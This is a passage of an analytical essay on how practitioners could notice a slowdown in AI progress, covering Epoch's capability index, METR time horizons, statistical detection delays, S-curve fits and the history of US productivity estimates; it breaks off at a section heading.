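# Noticing a Slowdown from Inside a Fast-Moving Field

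## What a slowdown is and three ways to miss it

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which a field progresses. The field's capabilities may keep improving, but by less each year than before. People who work in the field can fail to notice this for three reasons: the yearly figures fluctuate, the tests stop registering improvement, or they have grown used to a certain pace and assume it will continue. Artificial intelligence is the main case today because so many forecasts about it extend the recent pace into the future. Economics, information retrieval (the study of search) and laboratory psychology have longer records of the same difficulty.

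The psychological part came up in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview by Dwarkesh Patel with the former chief scientist of OpenAI, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Patel remarked on "how normal the slow takeoff feels", a slow takeoff being a gradual rather than sudden rise of AI to great power. He thought investing one percent of GDP in AI would once have felt like a bigger deal. Sutskever answered, "We get used to things pretty fast, it turns out." He added that the whole thing is abstract, because so far people feel it only by reading that some company has announced some dollar amount.

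Both men were describing a fast pace, with enormous spending, that had stopped feeling remarkable, rather than a slowdown. People who no longer notice a fast pace may still notice when it ends, just as someone who has stopped hearing a fan often notices when it switches off. It is an open question whether people inside a fast-moving field would notice if progress slowed, how long they would take, and whether the delay would be a mistake on their part. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed a version of this question in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, where they asked what might slow AI and whether anyone would see it coming. One possible cause, which Narayanan had proposed, is that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, so developers must wait for that data.

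### Level, rate and change of rate

Suppose a field scores its best system once a year and gets these (invented) results.

| Year | Level | Gain over the year | Change in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 120 | +20 | |
| 2 | 140 | +20 | 0 |
| 3 | 160 | +20 | 0 |
| 4 | 170 | +10 | −10 |
| 5 | 180 | +10 | 0 |
| 6 | 190 | +10 | 0 |

The level reaches a new record every year. The rate halves after year 3, so that is the change point, the date when the underlying rate shifts. The last column shows the change point only once, as −10 in year 4, and then returns to zero. Someone who follows the field through announcements mostly sees the level, and "our best system yet" is true in both year 3 and year 4.

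Measuring a level takes one reading, a rate takes two, and a change in rate takes three. Each reading has its own error, so the change in rate, which matters most here, is also the least certain. People also confuse the three in arguments. "Hitting a wall" means that a field's rate of progress is near zero, while "slowing" means only that the rate is lower than it was. A field that gained 10 in a year hasn't hit a wall, but it may still be slowing.

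### "Slowing" on which scale?

Most arguments about the pace of AI rely on two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, maintains it.

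The same progress can appear as a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as an ever-steeper curve on a chart of the time horizon in hours. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. The best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. At 5 points to a doubling, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or about a sevenfold increase in the horizon.

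Now let the pace halve, to 7 ECI points a year, and start from a horizon of one hour. In the last fast year the horizon goes from 1 hour to about 7, a gain of 6 hours. In the first slow year it grows only 2.6-fold, but from a higher base, to about 18 hours, a gain of more than 11. Measured in ECI points, progress has slowed by half. Measured in hours, the slow year is the best on record. (Epoch gave the conversion only as a rough one at launch, so this is an illustration and no forecast.)

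A logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, would make the slowdown visible again. If *L* is the level, *L′* its rate and *L″* the change in its rate, a linear chart bends downward when *L″* < 0, while a logarithmic chart bends downward when *L* · *L″* < (*L′*)². Many series meet only the second condition, so whether they are slowing depends on the scale. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 rise by 3, then 5, then 7, which is acceleration on a linear scale, but their growth factor falls from 4 to 2.25 to about 1.8, which is a slowdown on a logarithmic scale. The steady years in the invented table are also ambiguous, because gains of 20 points amount to growth of 20%, then 17%, then 14%.

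Epoch intends the ECI to be linear, so that going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, and it treats only relative changes of slope as signs of faster or slower progress. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can support such comparisons. Saying how fast capability is growing requires a unit that always stands for the same amount of "better", as a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of "hotter", and he argues that AI has no such unit. His objection is especially strong against the horizon in hours. If capability were proportional to hours, each doubling would add as much as all earlier progress combined, and few people would say that a few months' work had achieved that.

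Taking logarithms doesn't solve the problem either. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If he is right, models improving at a constant rate would seem to advance quickly from about 2 to 30 minutes and then slow down.

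A change of scale can hide a gradual slowdown more easily than an abrupt one. Switching to another smooth scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so if the slope suddenly halves on one scale, it also halves at that date on the other. This holds even on the chart in hours, where the curve then begins to steepen again. A gradual slowdown has no such sudden change in slope. Even an abrupt one is visible only with closely spaced readings, because one reading a year shows only the total gain for each year.

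### Visible gains and underlying progress

Outsiders can chart only visible gains, which are the improvements that developers reveal through released products or published results. Underlying progress also includes models that a company has finished but kept private.

The difference had a measurable effect in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data. METR found that the company's own version of the ECI had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The case for a faster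 rate is weaker still with the public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at those models could have argued that the rate was unchanged apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos, and that the internal models rule this out.

The evidence is limited to one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

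In this case, outsiders couldn't see an acceleration, and they could miss a slowdown for the same reason. Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A company with that many models in reserve could keep releasing at its usual pace for months after its research had slowed. It could also hold back its best model for safety reasons, which could make its progress look stalled to outsiders.

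### An unchanged pace, a permanent method

Perceived stability is the mistaken belief that a field's pace or methods have not changed, or the belief that they will not change. Someone can be wrong about the pace and right about the methods, or vice versa.

Assuming an unchanged pace is the simpler error, and it can hide a speed-up as well as a slowdown. thezvi was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many close observers: METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. thezvi takes a large change of mind now as a sign of an earlier mistake. That is too quick, I̶n̶

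asmuch as a forecast of little change can be the best one on the evidence to hand and still turn out wrong.

A subtler error is to assume that the current method is permanent. It may be only a local optimum, a method that small changes cannot improve although a quite different method would do better. The usual analogy is a climber in fog who mistakes a low hill for the summit because every step leads down. A research field can make the same mistake if each group compares its method only with close variants.

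Sutskever described a field climbing such a hill. He said that scaling, which means getting better models by putting more data and computing power into a known recipe, had led everyone to do the same thing, until there were more companies than ideas. He expected current methods to go some distance and then "peter out", still improving but without producing systems that generalise as reliably as people do. When Patel asked what stalling would look like, Sutskever said that the companies would all look very similar and might still earn stupendous revenue, which means that sales figures would not reveal the stall.

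Many took this to mean that progress was ending. Within days, as The Decoder (2025) noted, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. His claim was about the method, so Epoch's straight line does not refute it. The line is consistent with the continued improvement he predicted, but it cannot test whether something important would be missing. He also has a stake in the claim, since his company's selling point is a different technical approach.

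### The data, the measures and the observer

A practitioner can miss a real slowdown because the data obscure it, the measures don't capture it, or the practitioner doesn't recognize it.

The data may be too sparse or noisy to show a slowdown, or may leave out the newest models. They are weakest early on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two reasons for not fitting an S-shaped curve, which levels off, to its time horizons. METR has seen no evidence of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

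Measures may fail to register a slowdown, or may cover only part of the field. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks a computer can check, but that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. Weak performance on such work is not evidence that progress on it is slowing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations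 of METR's chart predict. But growth can fall short of a forecast without slowing, and five months of data from one company cannot show whether it slowed in this case.

An observer may have adequate evidence of a slowdown and still not conclude that there was one. Only this failure is a bias, meaning a systematic gap between what people believe and what their evidence supports. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the evidence supports, by multiplying the odds of a slowdown before seeing the evidence by how many times likelier the evidence is with a slowdown than without one. Suppose a practitioner starts with a 10% chance of a slowdown, or odds of 1 to 9. Noisy figures that are twice as likely under a slowdown raise the chance to about 18%, so it is still reasonable to believe the pace is steady, even if the slowdown is real. A test that gives the same reading either way leaves the chance at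 10%. If the evidence is twenty times as likely under a slowdown, the chance should rise to about 69%, and a practitioner who stays near 10% has made an error of judgement. So has one who relies on a test despite knowing that it has stopped registering gains.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a failure to recognise a slowdown that has happened, and a false alarm is the announcement of one that has not. A person can avoid all false alarms by never announcing a slowdown, or avoid misses by announcing one every year. Demanding stronger evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between the change point and when the evidence is strong enough to establish it. How much delay to accept depends on the harm each error would do. A laboratory that misses a slowdown may keep funding a method that is yielding less, while a government that believes a false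 alarm may put off safety rules that it needs soon.

A list of missed slowdowns therefore proves little about how practitioners think unless we also know how often they raised false alarms and what evidence they had at the time. We also need to look at accelerations to tell whether people assume a constant pace or are optimistic about their field. Those who assume a constant pace should be late to notice changes in either direction, whereas optimists should be late to notice slowdowns but quick to notice accelerations.

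## How long noise hides a change of pace

To judge whether someone was slow to recognise a slowdown, we need to know how long an unbiased observer would take. That depends on the size of the slowdown, the noise in the readings, and above all whether the noise cancels out as readings accumulate.

### When errors cancel out

Suppose an index rises in a straight line until its slope drops once, by *d* points per year. *t* years after the drop, the true level is *d* × *t* points below the old line. An observer gets *m* readings a year. Each reading differs from the true level by a random error with standard deviation *s* (roughly the size of a typical error), and the errors are independent.

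The observer compares each reading with the old line and estimates *d* from the shortfalls. Late readings count for much more than early ones, because the shortfall starts at zero and grows. The standard error of the estimate, which is the typical miss of the estimate itself, equals *s* divided by the square root of the sum of the squared times. Over *T* years that sum comes to about *mT*³/3. If the observer wants the estimate to stand *z* standard errors clear of zero before believing in a slowdown, the wait is

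*T* = (3*z*²*s*² / (*m* *d*²))^(1/3)

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and slows to 7.5. If there are ten readings a year with errors of 2 points, and the measured slowdown must be three standard errors from zero, the wait *T* is the cube root of 0.192, which is 0.58 years, or about seven months. By then the index is a little over four points below its old trend line and about the same distance above its level when the slowdown began.

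After seven months, the evidence reaches three standard errors on average, but half of observers will have unlucky readings and need longer. An observer who wants about an 84% chance of crossing that threshold has to wait another six weeks, until the expected signal is four standard errors. Doubling the number of readings shortens the wait by only a fifth, while halving the errors shortens it by more than a third.

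### When shocks last

Measurement errors may cancel out, since a model's lucky test score doesn't make its successor any better. But luck in research permanently shifts the level of capability, and these shifts accumulate. A good idea usually improves every later model, and a laboratory whose big training run fails may stay behind schedule for a long time.

Let *v* be the standard deviation of these shocks over one year. Over *T* years they typically add up to *v*√*T*, less than *v* × *T*, because good and bad luck partly offset each other. The slowdown meanwhile opens a gap of *d* × *T*. The gap is *z* times the typical sum of the shocks when

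*T* = *z*²*v*² / *d*²

With *v* = 4 and the other numbers as before, that is 144 / 56.25, or about two and a half years. More frequent readings no longer help, because the readings are already exact in this version. The observer doesn't know whether the field has slowed or has had a run of bad luck, and can only find out by waiting.

The size of the slowdown matters far more here too. With the same invented index, the waits are as follows.

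| New pace (old pace 15) | Wait if errors cancel out | Wait if shocks last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 7.5 | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 12 | 13 months | 16 years |

An observer would notice a complete halt within a year either way, but could remain unsure for 16 years whether a field had slowed by a fifth.

These numbers aren't far from those of a real index. Epoch AI lists 13 models that set a new record on the ECI in the 21 months up to June 2026, about seven a year. Calculated from its table, their scores scatter around a straight line by about 1.2 points. If all of that scatter is error that cancels out, it would take about six months to establish that the pace had halved from 14 points a year to 7. If every departure from steady growth was instead a lasting shock, *v* is about 4 and it would take about three years. Thirteen models are too few to tell which description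 is closer. The series also contains only record-setting models, and a slower field sets fewer records, so an observer would get fewer readings just when they need them.

Measurement can produce lasting errors as well. METR (2026) estimates each model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its passes and failures on the same set of tasks. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen report that for 29% of those tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate of how long a human needs, because timed attempts were missing or unusable. If the experts misjudge a group of long tasks, the time horizons of all models good enough to attempt them shift in the same direction, and averaging over models won't remove the error. In a January note from METR (2026), a main contributor to the time-horizon paper complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

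Both formulas give lower bounds, because they take the old slope and the date of the break as known. In practice the observer has to estimate the old slope from a record of limited length. If that record covers *T*₀ years, and *T*\* is the wait from either formula, the actual wait *T* follows from

1/*T* = 1/*T*\* − 1/*T*₀

With two years of earlier data, seven months becomes about ten. With five years of earlier data, the two and a half years for lasting shocks become more than five. If the earlier record is shorter than *T*\*, there is no solution, because the old pace stays so uncertain that no amount of new data would be enough to detect a change. This could happen with Epoch's straight line, which begins in September 2024. If the pace halved in September 2026 and shocks of 4 points a year were permanent, the expected evidence from the ECI would level off at about 2.5 standard errors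 and never reach three.

Detection takes even longer when the date of the break is unknown. An observer who tries every possible date will find one at which the slope seems to change by chance alone, so alarm rules have to require a higher *z*.

### S-curves that look like exponentials

So far the slope has changed abruptly. Many people expect AI to slow gradually, along an S-curve that rises ever faster, passes a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic,

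*L* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *r* the initial growth rate. Long before the midpoint this is almost the same as the exponential *K*e^(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of exactly 1 − *L*/*K*, so the S-curve falls short of the exponential by the same percentage as the share of the ceiling it has reached. When it has covered a tenth of the way, it is 10% below. For a time horizon that starts out doubling every four months, that happens about a year before the midpoint, and nobody could spot a 10% shortfall in a series whose successive models differ by much more than that.

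If we double *K* and move the midpoint one doubling time later, the early part of the curve barely changes. This helps explain why METR is reluctant to fit S-curves to its horizons.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 models that METR had classed as the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve the yearly gain in the horizon had peaked eight months before they published.

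Much of this comes from the scale. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for an old model as for a new one. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so a 10% miss on a four-hour horizon counts 3,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a four-minute one. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the handful of models from 2025, and over a stretch that short almost any curve looks straight. The average squared error was about 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair, since the two fits minimise different things and each curve was tested on the data it was fitted to.

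In their second argument, they split capability into the base model and the reasoning that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1, and multiply the two. Each part follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of S-curves with staggered midpoints grows exponentially at first, then by a factor that shrinks as one part after another levels off, and finally reaches a plateau. A long exponential could thus come from a series of technologies that each level off, and its continuation would depend on another breakthrough of the same size. Their fit puts the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. It gives nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until July 2026, so nobody could have tested it against METR's trend when it came out.

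The simple S-curve failed sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next AI model released after the analysis departed from the fitted curve. The essay compares the paper to forecasts by UN demographers, who kept predicting that birth rates would level off while they continued to fall, and by energy analysts, who expected every year that the growth of solar power would flatten. It argues that a curve that must bend eventually won't necessarily bend when someone analyses it.

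One high reading refutes a particular ceiling but doesn't rule out a higher one. Ge and colleagues had also called continued exponential growth plausible and presented their work as an alternative. The argument reappeared as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML under a less cautious title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though the abstract still disclaims any rigorous forecast.

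For people who know nothing about why a trend holds, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If the current era of AI began in 2019, that gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The 22% figure depends on an assumed probability distribution that the essay expresses some doubt about. The estimate is a sensible starting point, but the chance of the trend ending that soon is too large to ignore.

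*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's task results, estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model together. It tries four shapes for ability over time: a straight line (which means exponential growth of the horizon), two curves that can speed up, and one that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well and differ only in their forecasts. The horizon reaches one month in November 2027 on one of the accelerating curves and in September 2028 on the straight line, but almost never reaches one month on the curve that levels off.

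A commenter from METR replied that the results go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that an exponential or something slightly faster would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted all four curves with the older data included. They still scored almost the same, though the early models add a kink that no smooth curve fits well. Fithian and Nguyen criticize how METR estimates horizons but don't challenge the exponential growth. They point out that the estimates don't use release dates, so METR hasn't built the trend into them.

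In early 2026, a practitioner could reasonably have either expected the exponential trend to continue or doubted that it would. The available data were not enough to conclude that growth had already fallen below that trend.

### American productivity, seen at the time

Later evidence confirmed that the growth of American labour productivity slowed in the 1970s, so we can check how long experts took to recognise it. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and living standards depend on its trend in the long run. It grew by close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, by 1.5% from 1973 to 1995, and by about 3% again from 1996, according to Kahn and Rich's article *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Federal Reserve Bank of New York, November 2006).

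Economists at the time recognised the slowdown only gradually. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, reviewed what economists had published each year. The President's Council of Economic Advisers put trend growth at 2.8% in early 1970, then lowered it to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The Council thus took about six years after the change to recognise its full size. Academic economists did not begin to agree that there had been a slowdown until the late 1970s. The delay probably did harm. Kahn and Rich cite the common view that policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow, set interest rates too low and so contributed to double-digit inflation.

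By the formula for lasting shocks, the Council's six years were not too long and were, if anything, a little short. The formula fits this case well because a good year for productivity raises the level in all later years. Edge and colleagues report that the standard deviation of yearly growth is about as large as the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s. With *v* equal to *d*, the formula reduces to *T* = *z*². An observer who knew the old trend and the date of the break would have needed four years to reach two standard errors and nine years to reach three. After six years, the evidence would have stood at about two and a half standard errors.

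Economists were also slow to notice when growth sped up in the mid-1990s. Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, still put the trend at 1.1% in 1997. The Council's estimate was 1.2% in 1995 and 1.3% in early 1999, then jumped to 2.0% in 2000 and 2.3% in 2001. Estimates from the Congressional Budget Office and the private forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters followed much the same path. The economist Robert Gordon raised his own figure from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. Optimism alone therefore cannot explain why economists were late to recognize a slowdown.

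### A rule that is slow for good reason

Edge and colleagues compared these estimates with a simple rule. Each year, take the old estimate of the trend and move it a fixed fraction of the way towards the growth that has just occurred:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest growth − old estimate)

The fraction, 0.115, is called the gain. The rule is a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity observed only through noise. The simple version used here is the best possible rule if the trend drifts by small random steps. The right gain depends on how large those steps are compared with the yearly noise, and 0.115 is right when the noise is about eight times as large as the steps.

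Such a rule adjusts slowly. If growth drops to a new level and stays there, the gap between the estimate and the new level shrinks by 11.5% a year, so half the adjustment takes about 5.7 years and nine tenths takes almost 19. A very bad year, such as 1974, speeds this up. The table gives the Council's estimates next to the rule's, in per cent a year. One version of the rule uses the data that economists had in January of each year, and the other uses the data as they stood in 2004, after many revisions.

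| Year | Council's estimate | Rule, data of the time | Rule, revised data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1974 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1977 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1979 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1980 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 1995 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1999 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The Council and the rule don't always use the same measure of productivity, so their levels aren't strictly comparable, but their movements match closely. In the 1990s the rule also reproduces the turning points of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, including a small dip in 1997 that looks absurd in hindsight because productivity was accelerating.

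That dip came from the data. In January 1997 the official figure for productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7%. It was revised to 1.3% a year later and to 2.5% by January 1999. The figures economists had in 1997 showed no acceleration. Late in 1999 the government's statisticians also changed how they measure output, which raised measured growth for many past years at once and explains much of the jump in everyone's estimates in early 2000.

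Early figures that are later revised can also speed up recognition. In the 1970s, the first figures made the slump look worse than the revised ones did. With the revised data, the rule would still have put the trend at 1.9% in 1980, half a percentage point above its estimate from the data of the time. Economists of the 1970s would probably have recognised the slowdown even later if they had had more accurate figures.

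People's behaviour also fits gradual learning. In Edge and colleagues' model economy, a permanent rise in productivity growth that everyone recognises at once pushes up long-term interest rates and sharply reduces employment and investment. If people instead learn about it through the updating rule, there is a long boom and interest rates rise slowly, which is closer to what happened in the late 1990s. This evidence is indirect because it depends on the model, but it concerns households and firms as well as forecasters.

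The close match suggests that the experts were slow because their inference was sound, but the right gain is very uncertain. Edge and colleagues also tried gains of 0.078 and 0.219. Half the adjustment takes eight and a half years with the lower value and less than three with the higher. The higher gain makes the estimates jumpier than those that economists published, so the experts behaved like people with a low gain. It is harder to say whether a low gain was right, though Edge and colleagues note that errors in the first figures would call for an even lower one. The rule also assumes that the trend drifts a little every year. If the trend instead stays put for decades and then moves suddenly, a method designed for sudden moves should be faster.

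### Three series instead of one

James Kahn and Robert Rich built such a method at the New York Fed. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), they assume that the trend has two states, high growth and low growth, and calculate the probability of being in each. They also use data on hourly pay and on consumer spending per hour worked. In the long run, both should rise at the same rate as productivity, since technical progress drives all three, but their short-term fluctuations are partly independent.

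Averaging several series can shorten the wait considerably. Quarterly productivity growth, expressed as a yearly rate, has a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points around an average of 2.3%, and in 43% of quarters it is either above 5% or below zero. If three series had independent shocks of equal size, averaging them would cut *v*² to a third and shorten the wait in proportion, from nine years to three in the case above. Real series are less independent, but Kahn and Rich report in a draft of their technical paper that productivity data alone are not enough to establish a change of state and that the other series are crucial. More data doesn't always help, though. When they added share prices, which one might expect to react fastest, the estimates became more erratic, even in hindsight.

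Kahn and Rich tested the method on the data available each August from 1993. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 it was almost the same as in hindsight. They conclude that the method would have given a first sign of the 1997 change within a year and a conclusive one within two. It took the recession of 2001, when productivity held up, for most economists to accept that faster growth would last. A few optimists had proclaimed a "new economy" as early as 1997, but Kahn and Rich doubt that they reached that view by analysing the data.

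The test is a little weaker than it sounds. It used the data available at the time, but the researchers designed the method after the acceleration, when they already knew that American productivity had spent long periods at two different speeds. A forecaster in 1997 would first have had to think of looking for two speeds.

The next slowdown was a fairer test of the method, which at first did badly. From the third quarter of 2005, weak growth in pay raised the estimated probability of a return to low growth. The probability fell after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised the pay figures upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich put it at less than 5% and called the episode a "false alarm".

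Later estimates put the start of the slowdown before that article appeared. Kahn and Rich (2011), in *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, used their own method to date the return of slow growth to 2004. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, found that growth slowed across industries and regions after the early to mid-2000s, and concluded that this was too early for the 2008 recession to have been the cause. Foerster, Matthes and Seitelman (2020), in *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth*, also date the start of the low-growth period to 2004.

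So the 2005 warning pointed to the right conclusion, but two careful economists dropped it when they had better data. They may still have been right to drop it, because the revision removed the grounds for the warning, and reaching the correct conclusion from faulty figures had been partly luck. But a probability below 5% was far too low, since the trend had probably already turned.

A commentary from the Cleveland Fed (2025), which applies the same method, gives a more favorable account, reporting that the method detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years. In November 2006, the method still showed fast growth as almost certain. That was less than two years into the slowdown if it began in 2005, but nearly three years in if it began in early 2004. Much of the evidence for the start date comes from the method's own later estimates, so its speed is hard to judge independently.

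Economists outside the Fed took longer. In September 2014, ten years after the shift, DeLong (2014) wrote that he was "slowly, hesitantly, and unwillingly" coming to the conclusion that he had to revise his beliefs about technological change. Noise explains some of that delay, since there had been enough of it to hide the slowdown from a method built to find it, but it doesn't explain why he was unwilling.

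## When the measures of progress run out or change

Taking more measurements reduces noise, but it can't correct a measure that has reached its limit or changed. If every good model already scores 99% on a test, scores will stay nearly the same whether progress continues or slows. And when evaluators replace the tasks, the testing software or the statistical methods, the measured pace of progress can change even though the models are the same.

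### How the two main measures work

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A program then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores, in their case 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It uses no release dates, so the steady rise of the index over time comes from the scores alone.

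The approach resembles item response theory, which psychologists use to compare people who took different exams. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Item response theory normally uses answers to single questions, but Ho and colleagues use the average score on each benchmark because results for single questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence on the index without adding information.

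For the time horizon, METR fits almost the same curve, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human time *t*, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR runs each model on about 230 tasks, typically eight times per task, and picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

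*How to game the METR plot* argues that once you assume this formula, a model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. This is half right, because the trend also depends on how quickly the gains come. If the tasks are spread fairly evenly along the logarithm of their length, each additional success multiplies the horizon by a similar factor, so steady gains in tasks solved will look exponential in hours. But a field whose best model solved one more task every two years would fall far below the trend line, whatever the formula.

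### When a test runs out of room

Suppose four successive models improve by equal steps, and we follow them on a single benchmark using the formula for the ECI.

| Model | *α*(*C* − *D*) | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 98.2% | 10.1 |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 1.6 |

On a chart of raw scores, this steady progress looks like a slowdown because the benchmark is saturated. The ECI corrects for the shape of the curve and counts the last step as equal to the first. But if the fourth model had improved only half as much, it would still have scored 99.3%, less than half a question below its actual score on a 100-question test. People who use the corrected scale therefore can't see a real slowdown once a benchmark is saturated.

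An index can add harder benchmarks when models near the top score on the old ones, but difficulty is also hard to estimate when most models score near the bottom. In late 2025 the hardest benchmarks in the collection, including the mathematics test FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the best models. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overstated the difficulty of such tests, because few models had yet done well on any of them. If so, the first models to succeed would receive too much credit until more results came in, and part of the resulting jump in the index would be an artefact.

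METR has had too few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence intervals, but they remained wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. No task in it was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

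This follows from the formula, which would give no finite horizon to a model that passed every task, because a larger *h* would always make the perfect record more likely. Only failures hold the estimate down, so when a model fails few tasks, each failure affects it greatly. Two models with true horizons of 20 and 40 hours would differ mainly on tasks that the suite hardly contains. This chart therefore could not have shown a slowdown that began once the best models were past 16 hours.

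According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update adds tasks that take humans far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. This lets the suite measure somewhat more capable models, but it could also distort the measured growth rate. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, growth will appear to slow when models reach them, and if they are easier, it will appear to speed up.

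Real work doesn't run out in this way, but the mix of tasks can change. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours. Both rates have plenty of room to rise. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for some kinds of coding. The overall rate could therefore level off while the agents keep improving, if researchers respond by giving them harder jobs, or rise while the agents stay the same, if researchers give them more of the monitoring.

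### Faulty tasks and uncertain times

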